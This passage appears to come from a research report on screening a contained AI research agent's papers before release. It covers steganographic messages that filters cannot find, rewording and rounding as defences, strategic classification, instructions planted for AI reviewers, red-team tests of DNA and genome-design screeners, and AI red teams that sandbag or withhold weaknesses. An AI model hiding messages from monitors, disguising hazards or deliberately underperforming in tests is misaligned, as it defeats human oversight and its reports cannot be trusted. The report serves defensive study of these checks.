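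Reviewers also need a recipient to test. In the reasoning experiments, the same model wrote and read the text, so reviewers could use a second copy of the agent. That would not reveal a message meant for a person with a secret key. The copy might also do badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues think deliberate failure is harder here than in an ordinary test, because ignoring the text completely would look suspicious and the copy would have to guess how well the sentinel was doing.

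The gap therefore seems more useful for investigating a specific suspicion than for screening every paper. Its advantage is that it measures how useful the hidden information is rather than how much there is, so one important hidden bit can produce a large gap, while a harmless watermark produces none. But it cannot detect a hazard that any capable reader could recognise and use, since both readers would gain equally.

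### Messages that no efficient filter can find

Reviewers might know exactly what they wanted to forbid and still be unable to recognise it in time. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, which became a paper at the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, proved this for a filter that checks a language model's outputs. They showed that for every model with a wide enough range of outputs, there is a second model of similar speed, and a standard of harm, with two properties:

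- The second model's outputs are harmful by that standard.
- No efficient filter can tell them from the first model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

A filter is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to set but slow to solve, even with extra computers, because each step depends on the one before. The second model hides such a puzzle in its output, and whether that output counts as harmful depends on the solution. A filter that cannot solve the puzzle in time cannot distinguish the output from ordinary text. The problem is not undecidable, since someone with enough time could solve the puzzle and classify the output correctly.

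Ball and colleagues use their theorem to criticise "Scientist AI", which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. A Scientist AI would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. Bengio's group suggested that one such system could propose experiments while a more powerful one judged whether they were safe. Ball and colleagues reply that even the more powerful system might miss some dangerous proposals. They add that the purpose of the second system is unclear if the first is trustworthy by design. They also argue that some actions can be judged only by carrying them out, which a system that never acts cannot do.

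Their doubt that a second system is needed is the weakest part of this criticism. Operators may reasonably want a check because they are unsure whether the first system is as trustworthy as its designers intended. The theorem does show that making the guard stronger, or giving it no goals, cannot guarantee that it catches everything.

The main objection is that the construction is contrived. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, point out that the proof changes the model and the standard of harm together, which allows a covert channel between the two that the filter cannot detect. They consider this incompatible with their requirement that a system behave as expected when nobody is attacking it.

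Ball and colleagues concede that the model they built for a related theorem, about filtering prompts, may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that weaknesses that seemed artificial have led to real attacks before. For example, experts had regarded a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain as a theoretical edge case before someone exploited it in 2016 and stole more than $60 million.

Villa and colleagues' objection has less force for a release review, because the presence of a recipient could have the same effect as a changed standard. The same text is harmful only if somebody can extract the message. But the theorem proves only that such a model could exist, not that training is likely to produce one. An outsider without a shortcut would also have to solve the puzzle, and reviewers who knew where to look could work on it for just as long. The result is a good reason not to promise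 perfect screening, but it gives little indication of how often screening would fail.

### Rewording and standard formats

Reviewers can try to destroy a hidden message without finding it. During the Second World War, a censor disrupted one by changing "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram. The reply, "is father dead or deceased?", revealed that the exact word mattered.

Anwar and colleagues tested the modern equivalent on their loan summaries by having a language model reword each one lightly or thoroughly. The trained reader then tried to make the correct decision from the reworded summary. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

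| Where the hidden fact was | Accuracy before rewording | After light rewording | After thorough rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

Light rewording left most of the signals hidden in formatting intact. Thorough rewording removed many more of them but barely affected signals hidden in the meaning. Anwar and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, since a faithful rewording has to preserve the text's meaning.

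Thorough rewording also introduced errors. A language model compared 600 summaries with their reworded versions and judged that light rewording preserved the content in 97% of cases and thorough rewording in 84%. In one case the rewording kept a figure for annual expenses but called it monthly, a twelvefold error. In others, 12 years became "a decade and a half", and an exact amount became a vague one. For loans that should have been refused, thorough rewording of summaries with nothing hidden in them cut the accuracy of decisions from 67% to 59%, because the vaguer language removed some of the bad news.

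If papers were damaged at the same 16% rate, a batch the size of OpenAI's mathematics release would contain about 116 damaged manuscripts. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes than the small open-weight one in this experiment, but a research paper has many more details to get wrong than a loan summary. A reader who relied on a paper with a changed dose or a missing qualification could be harmed even if the original had contained no hidden message.

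Reviewers could limit the damage from rewording by letting the model change only the prose and having a program confirm that every number, unit and equation is unchanged. Anything hidden in the numbers, units or equations would survive. Reviewers should also use a different model from the agent, since a second copy of the agent might preserve the message on purpose.

Reviewers can convert every paper to the same template and reproduce the figures from the underlying data, which removes layout choices that could hide a message but have no scientific value. They can also round measurements to the precision the experiment justifies. Unnecessary digits are hard to check because nobody can predict what they should be, and each one can carry up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. In a table of 10,000 measurements, removing two such digits from each would eliminate room for about 66,000 bits, or 8,000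 characters of plain text. However, other researchers may want the unrounded data for their own analysis.

For a simulation, reviewers could run the program again with their own random numbers and publish those results instead of the agent's. This comes close to Lampson's masking, because the agent no longer chooses the exact figures. Rerunning the program takes more computing time, and the method wouldn't work for laboratory measurements that are too expensive to repeat.

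### Capacity and a recipient who knows the scheme

These measures matter most when the agent has a lot to hide. Suppose formatting and rewording leave the agent with 200 choices per paper, each between two equally good options. A paper could then carry at most 200 bits, or about 25 characters. A detailed method of 30,000 characters would need 1,200 papers, although compression could reduce that severalfold. If each paper had a relative entropy of 0.01 bits, the total would be 12 bits, and Cachin's lower limit on the chance of a miss would fall to about 0.02%. Reviewers could approach that limit only with a good baseline, but reducing capacity forces the agent to use more papers and so leave more evidence.

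Limiting how much hidden data a paper can carry gives much less protection against short messages than against long ones. A recipient might learn from a single bit which of two published methods works, and that bit would fit in almost any paper.

The evidence is mixed on whether a copy of the agent could read even a short hidden message without prior agreement. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to disguise its reasoning, other readers based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than readers based on the newer GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may be able to decode one another's text to some extent, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards made it less likely to try.

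Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. A model learned to vary the tone of loan summaries according to the applicant's nationality. When asked to identify the nationality from those summaries, it was right only 44% of the time, compared with 46% for a version without that training. Both versions could infer the loan decision from the tone 88% of the time. The model had therefore learned to send a signal that both versions could understand, but it could not reliably recover the applicant's nationality from it.

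That may change with more training. Anwar and colleagues adapted the task from an earlier study, in which a model first learned a scheme that anyone could read and then, after much longer training, switched to one that an untrained reader could not follow. In both studies, the model earned a better score when its summary led to the right decision later. Operators who scored a research agent by how well another copy used its papers would give it a similar incentive, and might also train the other copy to read hidden messages.

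## Hazardous findings presented as harmless ones

A hazardous finding can also pass a release review when nothing in the text is hidden. The paper describes the method in full and in ordinary language, but its title, stated purpose or field leads the screener to misjudge the method. Readers don't have to decode anything, so the agent doesn't need to arrange anything with a recipient beforehand.

### Topic, function and stated purpose

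A release review should judge a paper's function, meaning what a reader could do with it, but its topic and stated purpose are much easier to see. Suppose an engineer publishes a study of how the springs in a common door lock wear out. The topic is metal fatigue, and the stated purpose, which may be sincere, is to make better locks. But if the measurements show which worn locks open without a key, the paper would also help a burglar.

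Term lists screen papers by topic. A language model can partly identify a paper's function, but the topic also affects its scores. In the bioRxiv study, Sharma and colleagues also scored 500 random preprints from a server used mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science. The scores averaged 0.001 out of 5, which was probably right, since few such papers are biologically dangerous. But the comparison does not show how the model would score a hazardous method in a paper from an unlikely field.

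Language models are also swayed by how authors describe their results. Medical researchers often present a disappointing trial in favourable terms, a practice known as spin. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 22 language models 30 pairs of abstracts about cancer trials. Both abstracts in a pair reported the same trial, which had found no statistically significant benefit on its main measures, but only one abstract had spin. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models rated the treatment's benefit 3.38 points higher on average when they read the version with spin. Boutron and colleagues asked human experts the same question in 2014 and found a difference of only 0.71 points.

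When asked directly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly judged whether an abstract contained spin 97% of the time, but even the models that were good at detecting spin were swayed by it more than the experts were. The models also kept the spin when they rewrote the abstracts in plain language, so a screener that reads a summary of a paper may pick up the author's framing.

Being open about hazards could count against an author. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that language model reviewers undervalued research on negative topics such as bias and limitations, and tended to score similar topics higher when the framing was positive. If screeners behave the same way, a paper that warns about misuse might look more dangerous to them than one that describes the same method without a warning.

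These experiments used older models and measured opinions of benefit or quality, so they do not show how much framing would change a judgement about danger. Human experts are probably the best judges of what a method can do, because they know what else someone would need to make it work. But they know this mainly for their own field, and a review that assigns papers by topic would send a biological hazard presented as materials science to materials scientists.

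### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) formally models authors who adapt to a screener. It begins with the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. If a school used this to choose pupils, parents would soon buy large numbers of books that nobody reads.

The model has two players. Jury publishes a rule *f* that gives every case either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant knows the rule and can change a case from *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), which leaves a payoff of

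*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

Contestant gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance, so it changes its case only if doing so costs less than 2. Jury wants the verdict to match what the original case deserved, so it should choose a rule that still works after Contestant has responded to it.

Suppose a screener scores how safe each paper looks, in whole points from 0 to 10, and passes papers that reach a threshold. Five hazardous papers would score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 if their authors did not adapt. One hundred harmless papers would score from 6 to 10, with 20 at each score. Each added point subtracts 0.5 from an author's gain from passing, so an author will add up to three points but not four.

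| Threshold | Hazardous papers that pass | Average cost per harmless paper | Harmless papers flagged if their authors change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 | 0 of 100 |
| 7 | 2 of 5 | 0.1 | 20 of 100 |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 0.3 | 40 of 100 |
| 9 | 0 of 5 | 0.6 | 60 of 100 |

A threshold of 6 would perfectly separate hazardous papers from harmless ones if nobody adapted, but three hazardous papers pass once their authors adapt. A threshold of 9 stops all five hazardous papers, but it also means that 60 harmless papers need changes to pass, such as extra explanation or the removal of details that other researchers would want. The average burden on their authors is 0.6, or 30% of the value of passing. If these honest authors didn't know how to satisfy the screener, all 60 papers would be flagged.

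Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this average cost the social burden. They prove, for a broad class of cost functions, that any threshold more accurate than the one that would be best if nobody adapted also imposes a higher social burden. They recommend weighing accuracy against social burden, which will often mean choosing a threshold between the extremes. Operators worried about mass harm might reasonably choose a strict threshold. The burden would then fall mostly on fields whose harmless work already looks suspicious, probably including vaccine research. A strict threshold also rewards honest authors for learning how to satisfy the screener, the same skill a dishonest author needs.

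Operators can do better by changing what the score measures. If it depended mainly on the title and introduction, raising it by one point might take only 0.1 units of effort, and every hazardous paper could reach any threshold. If it depended on features that took 2 units of effort per point to change, a threshold of 6 would stop all five hazardous papers and require no effort from honest authors. Milli and colleagues' result does not rule this out, because it compares thresholds while the effort needed to change a paper stays the same.

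Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network. Spammers can easily reword a message, but removing a link to malicious software defeats the message's purpose. The researchers' classifier outperformed a standard one even when its assumptions about how hard it is for spammers to make each change were substantially wrong. An agent that wants to release a hazardous method likewise cannot leave the method out of the paper. It can more easily give the paper a misleading title, though that may also put off readers looking for the method.

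The basic model assumes the author knows the rule exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) considers an author who has to estimate it from examples. Keeping the rule secret might help a release review for a while, but Hardt and colleagues do not consider secrecy a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often learn them from the verdicts. Withholding the verdicts would slow an agent's learning, but it would also make it harder for an honest agent to fix a harmless paper.

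### Hazards missing from existing lists

A term list can include only what somebody has already named. If a contained research agent discovers a hazardous technique, its paper may be the first to describe the technique, and the agent chooses the name. Sharma and colleagues warn that AI models already produce new protein designs and synthetic sequences that fall outside rules written around known pathogens. A language model depends less on exact names, but its criteria and training examples also come from known hazards.

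Criteria based on function don't depend on names. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the seven outcomes in the July 2026 US policy can apply to research on any biological agent. They also cover the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy's case-by-case review of borderline research because lists could never cover everything the life sciences will discover.

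Other experts think the policy is too broad. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) says the policy would stop research needed to deal with infectious diseases, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. ASM's Allen Segal would rather invest in safer facilities and training. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter rules fear that vague wording will make it less clear which studies the government will fund.

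Broad wording is less of a problem in screening than in a funding ban, because wrongly flagging a paper takes some hours of an expert's time and delays the paper, while a wrongly banned project may never happen. Operators could therefore use function-based criteria to decide which papers experts should read, even if the same criteria would be too vague to justify withholding a paper.

Someone still has to recognise a finding's hazardous function, and experts may not know what to expect from a discovery that only the agent has made. The agent's experimental records could help by showing that it measured a property its paper never mentions. Official guidance on computational work may come later. The White House plans to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments involving both biology and AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring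 AI dangers* (2026).

### Instructions addressed to AI reviewers

Nikkei Asia and *Nature* reported in 2025 that some human authors had put instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, according to Smithsonian magazine. Machine learning conferences responded with penalties. ICLR treats such an instruction as attempted collusion, and if the instruction produces a favourable AI-written review, it also holds the reviewer responsible. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the organisers to reject every submission by the same author, even if some co-authors did not know about the instruction.

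ICML's organisers also used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. They caught 506 and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of them, according to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026). Evidently, language models in use in 2026 still followed such instructions fairly often.

It is unclear how well the penalties work. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) finds stronger evidence that AI policies are spreading than that they work. Penalties might also do little to deter an AI agent, which has no career to protect. A release review could instead give the screener only the text that a human reader would see, and hold back any paper that contains instructions to its reviewers.

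### Judging the method on its own

Reviewers can have the screener first judge the methods, results and code, which are hard to disguise, without the title, abstract and introduction. If the screener rates the paper much safer after reading those parts too, an expert can check whether the stated purpose justifies the difference. The bioRxiv scan did the opposite and used only titles and abstracts.

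Screening the method separately from its context will probably produce more false alarms, which were already common on advanced chemistry, because the same procedure may be routine in one study and alarming in another. Removing the introduction also leaves some of the framing in place, because the author chooses the vocabulary of the methods section.

Some software can check a design without relying on a description of it. *PEN-STACK* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a set of genome-design tools for AI agents that screens each design before releasing it. The screen's verdicts matched its own specification on all eight test designs. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues call this a self-consistency check and have not measured the screen's error rates. Even if the eight designs were a representative sample, the true error rate could be as high as 31% (at 95% confidence).

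Reviewers can also ask the screener what a reader could do after reading the paper. *WildSEEK* (2026) includes a rubric of this kind for answers from language models. An answer passes if someone planning harm would still have to supply all the key steps. It fails if it gives meaningful practical help, even if the instructions are incomplete or come with a token warning. The rubric would need adapting for research papers. Many harmless papers contain precise details so that others can repeat the work, and a strict reading of "any meaningful help" could fail a good number of them.

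The order of the questions also matters. When Yun and colleagues had the models look for spin and then rate the treatment in the same prompt, the average effect of spin fell from 3.38 points to 1.14. Telling the models which abstracts contained spin reduced it only to 1.94. The models were still swayed more than the experts. Asking both questions together helped less in a larger set of abstracts from other medical fields, where a language model had written the versions without spin.

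Using several reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Style over Substance*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 504 conference papers in a confident and a cautious style while keeping the scientific content the same. Six reviewer models from five developers then scored both versions. All six gave the confident version the higher score more often than the cautious one, by a factor of between 1.3 and 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one. Its scores also agreed best with those of human reviewers, so a model that agrees well with experts can still be influenced by style.

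The cautious versions contained about nine times as many hedging expressions as the original papers, so part of the effect may come from models giving lower scores to unusually hesitant prose. The models were also judging quality rather than danger. But the experiment shows that models from different developers can share a bias that averaging their scores would not remove.

Reviewers can differ more usefully in what they see and know. One model could read only the methods, and another could read the full paper and the agent's experimental records. An expert from a neighbouring field could look for uses that specialists in the stated field might overlook. But if any one reviewer can hold a paper back, their false alarms add up. Five reviewers who each wrongly flag 2% of harmless papers would together flag almost 10% if their mistakes were independent.

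## Testing a screener against deliberate concealment

Operators cannot learn from ordinary use how often concealed content gets past a release review, because they see only the attempts that failed. Real attempts may also be too rare to count. Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, has referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. To measure misses, operators need a red team that hides known content in papers and programs and counts how many pass review.

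### Designing the test

The operators should first write down what the test adversary knows about the screener, how many papers it can submit and whether it sees the verdicts. A screener might stop an agent that has never seen its criteria but fail against one that has read them, so a miss rate means little without these details.

*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) gives a good example of testing a screener against deliberate concealment. It describes software that checks an AI agent's plans for editing human genomes and allows, flags or refuses each one. The paper assumes an adversary who writes the text around a plan, chooses the order and timing of submissions, and can submit as many plans as it likes, but cannot change the screening rules or the log of decisions. It also lists what was not tested, including the step that turns a user's request into a plan.

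The red team then needs something to hide, and harmless stand-ins are better than real hazardous content, which would give the testers a dangerous collection. If the screener follows written criteria, the operators can temporarily forbid a harmless subject, such as how to make a particular blue dye, and see how often the red team gets the recipe through. But the screener may know more about dyes than about pathogens, or less, so the operators would have to check the results against those from a small, closely guarded set of real cases. Khan and Thorat (2026) warn in *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* that low-risk exercises may miss critical faults, while stricter ones may cause legal and ethical controversy. They also found little agreement on how to measure success or how much testing is safe.

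Each paper with a stand-in should have a twin without one. The screener has missed if it passes the paper with the stand-in, and has raised a false alarm if it flags the harmless twin. If it flags both, it is probably reacting to the paper's subject rather than the hidden content. To test the entire review, the operators can mix both kinds of paper with the agent's ordinary output without telling the human experts which are which.

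After repairing the faults, the operators need to test again with fresh cases. A repaired screener might catch all the old cases simply because its developers trained it on them.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the red team makes 300 attempts and the review catches every one. If the true miss rate is *m*, the probability of this result is (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

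*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If a screener catches all 300 attempts to hide hazardous content, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 1%. At any higher miss rate, it would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 300. When there are no misses, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a miss. A single miss in 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

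Even a 1% miss rate is a problem if the agent can submit many papers. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

The formula also assumes that the red team's attempts are independent. Ali and colleagues ran BioFirewall on 288 legitimate plans and it refused none, which puts the upper limit on its wrongful refusal rate at 1.03%. But all the plans came from three templates, and 280 differed only in the name of the gene. Counting each template as one independent case raises the limit to 63.2%. The researchers published both figures and did not claim that either would hold in real use. Likewise, a red team that hid its stand-in the same way in 300 papers would have a sample closer to one attempt than to 300.

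When a screener catches every red-team attack, the result applies only to the kinds of attack the red team tried. BioFirewall's monitor for plans split across several submissions caught all 120 scored attacks. The researchers built those attacks to exercise the monitor's two main mechanisms, and they describe the result as a check that the mechanisms work rather than a measure of robustness.

If the red team divides 300 attempts equally among ten kinds of concealment, it makes 30 attempts of each kind. Even with no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate for each kind would be 9.5%. An agent that knew which kind the screener missed most often would use it every time, so the highest miss rate matters more than the average. Lowering each limit to 1% would take about 3,000 attempts in total, or about 5,300 for 95% confidence that all ten limits hold at once. The test would still not cover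 kinds of concealment that nobody had thought of.

### What each verdict gives away

The red team should also measure how much an agent could learn from the review's verdicts. A verdict of "release" or "hold" carries at most one bit of information, so *n* verdicts can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possible screeners. Ten verdicts could in principle distinguish 1,024 threshold settings. A verdict usually carries less than one bit because the agent can often predict it. If a screener holds back 5% of papers, a verdict carries about 0.29 bits on average. A written explanation can carry far more, especially if it identifies the passage that caused the problem.

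These are upper limits, and an agent may learn much less. To measure how much verdicts help, the operators could give one group of testers a verdict after every attempt and give another group none. If the group without verdicts got 1% of its stand-ins through and the other got 10% through after twenty verdicts each, a miss rate measured without feedback would greatly understate how often an agent that can revise and resubmit would get past the screener.

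### The test of DNA order screening

The fullest real example of such a test comes from companies that make DNA to order. Their screening software mainly checks orders for similarity to known hazardous sequences. In late 2023, Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could design altered versions of a toxic protein that this software failed to detect. They generated thousands of variants of the toxin ricin, and these passed the screening software at two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, according to a Microsoft Research podcast with four of the researchers.

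Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft recalled that the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. But software that recognises new versions of ricin might still miss new versions of other proteins. The team therefore widened the test to 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins) and generated roughly 76,000 variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The team worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

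The four software tools in the test performed very differently before any updates. Schneier's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race* quotes an account in which two did fairly well, one had mixed results and another let most of the variants through. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of the variants. Developers then updated three of the tools.

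*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that average detection reached 97% after the repairs. This figure covers only the variants that computer predictions rated as more likely to keep their original function. eWeek gives an average of 72%, probably because that figure counts all the variants. The 97% is more relevant to safety, since a protein that no longer works poses little danger, but its reliability depends on the accuracy of the predictions.

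*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) later tested the repaired software on short pieces of the altered sequences. The origin of a short piece is harder to recognise because it contains less information. The test used 5,505 sequences of concern, most of them variants that at least three of the four tools had caught when whole, and 1,036 harmless sequences as controls. Two of the tools did about as well on most pieces as on whole sequences. Of the other two, one missed many hazardous sequences and one wrongly flagged many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better.

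The researchers summarised each tool's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of hazardous cases the tool flagged, TN the number of harmless cases it passed, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. A perfect tool scores 1 and a tool that is always wrong scores −1. The score treats the two kinds of error alike. For example, with 100 hazardous and 100 harmless cases, a tool that misses 30 and raises no false alarms scores 0.73, as does a tool that misses none and raises 30 false alarms. Operators worried about mass harm would much prefer the second tool, so a red team should report the two error rates separately.

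Wittmann and colleagues cite laboratory work with harmless proteins suggesting that the design tools tested may not be able to make a variant that both works and escapes the repaired software. They expect the software's advantage to shrink as design tools improve. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, another member of the team, would like such a study repeated every six months. Schneier is "not optimistic about this particular arms race". WBHM reported that the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall approved of the work but asked which vulnerabilities nobody has found yet. Testing more variants of the same kind would not answer his question, although the later test on pieces partly answered it.

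Software is only one part of a supplier's review. In June 2025 the US standards institute NIST ordered DNA that included viral sequences. The first supplier flagged the order and made NIST complete further customer checks. NIST then placed the same order with other suppliers and found that their procedures differed. Khan and Thorat describe another experiment, in which a team led by Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered disguised hazardous sequences with the FBI's knowledge and received them from most of the suppliers it tried. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, replied that the system had worked as intended. Such disputes are easier to avoid if the testers and those being tested agree beforehand on what counts as a miss.

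### Sharing the results safely

The Microsoft-led team followed a cybersecurity practice by keeping the weakness secret until the suppliers had fixes. It told the consortium's members about the weakness in about July 2024 and published in *Science* in October 2025. The researchers took a year and a half to nearly two years to decide what to publish, far longer than the first fix took. They withheld some details from their manuscript, and *Science*'s peer reviewers asked for those details.

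They settled on managed access, under which the nonprofit IBBIS (the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science) holds the sensitive data and code. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign agreements that include non-disclosure terms. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the material can be declassified if the risk falls, and that another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft paid for an endowment to keep the arrangement running. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said that rejected applicants receive the reasons and can challenge them.

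The team sorted the material into three tiers: the altered sequences, the sequences with labels showing which ones the software had flagged, and the code. Alexanian explained that the sequences alone might make things a bit easier for someone planning harm, and that the labeled sequences might make things quite a bit easier. The labels are verdicts, so her ranking supports the concern that verdicts help an adversary. The 2026 follow-up restricts access to its own record of which pieces each tool flagged.

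### What carries over to papers and code

Operators of a release review could copy most of this procedure, including confidential repairs, harmless controls and a later test with a new kind of case. They would have to keep the red team's records out of the agent's library, because the agent could learn the screener's weaknesses from the cases that got past it.

Scoring the test would be much harder for papers than for DNA. The DNA team could use a computer to estimate which of its 76,000 variants were likely to work. Nobody has an equivalent for prose, so an expert would have to judge whether a reader could still use the method hidden in each paper. If this took four hours per paper, scoring 300 attempts would take 1,200 hours. Code is easier to score if the stand-in is a harmless function, because the red team can run the program to check that the function works.

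The DNA tests also cover only some kinds of concealment. An altered sequence is roughly like a hazardous finding described in unfamiliar terms, and a sequence split into pieces is roughly like a finding divided among several papers. Neither resembles a secret message hidden in ordinary text, so a 97% detection rate for DNA variants is not evidence of how often a screener would catch such a message.

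A missed hazard may also be harder to recover from. Alexanian points out that a biological design cannot do harm until somebody makes it, which gives defenders another chance to stop it. The same is true of some hazardous papers, but a dangerous program may be ready to run as soon as someone downloads it.

### When a screener declines to look

Language models sometimes decline to examine material that looks dangerous, and testers must decide how to count those cases. Ali and colleagues asked three Anthropic models to screen 844 protein sequences: 482 stand-ins for toxins and 362 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a verdict on every sequence and allowed all the stand-ins. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to judge 399 of the stand-ins and 136 of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 declined to judge 368 stand-ins and 24 harmless sequences.

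| Model | How declined cases count | Stand-ins caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Left out | 2.4% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | As detections | 83.2% | 37.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | Left out | 28.1% | 1.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | As detections | 83.0% | 8.0% |

Sonnet's detection rate is about 35 times as high when declined cases count as detections as when they are left out, although its responses are identical. Leaving them out bases the rate on only 83 of the 482 stand-ins. Counting them as detections makes sense if the review holds back everything the model declines to judge. If the review released those cases, Sonnet would have stopped two of the 482, or 0.4%.

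Ali and colleagues treat a refusal as a policy response that correlates with hazard, not as a judgement that a sequence is hazardous. This distinction is especially important for concealment, because if a model refuses to read papers that look dangerous, an author who makes a paper look harmless may remove the reason for refusal, and the model then has to find the hazard by reading. A red team could test this by submitting the same stand-in openly and in concealed form, recording refusals, technical failures and verdicts separately each time. A screener whose detections on the open versions were mostly refusals might do very badly on the concealed ones.

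The low detection rates probably don't carry over to research papers, since a language model can learn much less from a string of letters representing a protein than from a methods section. A classifier built for protein sequences caught 72% of the same stand-ins and falsely flagged 1.1% of the harmless sequences. The 72% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 89%.

Changing the model behind a screener can also invalidate its test results. DeepSeek's model caught none of the toxin stand-ins in one early measurement but 78% of those it judged in a later one. The researchers attribute the difference to instability between versions, though they did not keep detailed results from the first measurement. Operators would need to repeat the red team's work whenever the model changed, including when a supplier updated it under the same name.

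### AI systems as the red team

Human testers could hardly write thousands of varied research papers, so an AI system would have to make most of the attempts to hide hazardous content from the screener. It might also be the best available stand-in for the research agent, with similar knowledge and skill. But its failures are evidence of a good screener only if it was trying to succeed.

A model might refuse to take part because the task looks harmful, but operators can see and count refusals. They would have more trouble noticing a model that holds back while appearing to cooperate. A scheming model could have a reason to hold back, since operators would fix any weakness in the screener that it reported. If a model could get 10% of its stand-ins past the screener but deliberately failed in 70% of its attempts, the operators would measure a miss rate of 3%.

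A model asked to attack a screener knows it is being tested. Recognising a test matters more when operators want to learn whether the research agent would hide something without being asked, because an agent that suspects a test can behave well until it is over. Models often suspect a test, according to OpenAI research reported by Exame. Suspicion may not change what a model does, but good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Using the agent's normal assignments and the real review would make a test harder to recognise, though an agent that expects every paper to be checked might behave well anyway.

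Operators can partly check whether an AI red team is trying by giving it a copy of the screener with deliberate faults and seeing how many it finds. If it misses easy ones, its failure to beat the real screener is little evidence that the screener works. Finding them all is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model that guessed which faults were deliberate could report those and withhold any others.

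A second red team, made up of people or a model from another developer, would make withholding easier to notice. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. If the teams searched independently and every weakness was equally easy to find, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together they found 25, so about five would be unreported. The estimate would be too low if both teams overlooked the same difficult weaknesses, or if the AI system withheld ones that people were unlikely to find.

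An AI red team is therefore much better at showing that a screener is weak than at showing that it is strong. If a stand-in gets through, the screener has missed it, whatever the model's motives. Operators can use the successful attempts to repair the screener, but should keep them out of the research agent's library and training data. Otherwise the test would give the agent practice at evading the screener, which containment was supposed to prevent.

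## Release rules that leave less to the screener

A good red team will usually find something that the screener misses, so operators also need release rules that limit the harm when a hazardous output gets through. The main drawback of all such rules is that some useful research comes out late, in a reduced form or not at all.

### Releasing less

Operators can set questions in advance and release only the agent's answers. A form with 20 yes-or-no questions and five three-digit numbers can carry at most 20 + 5 × log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 70, which is enough for about nine characters of plain text. An agent could not send out a detailed method in such a form, though it could still send a very short message.

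Releasing only a short answer suits questions whose answers are useful without the reasoning behind them. A drug company that asks which of 500 compounds to test first needs only one name, which carries at most nine bits, and it will soon learn from its own laboratory tests whether the advice was good. A mathematician who asks whether a conjecture is true would be much less satisfied with a bare yes. The operators would also learn nothing about questions they had not thought to ask, and an AI researcher may be most valuable on those questions.

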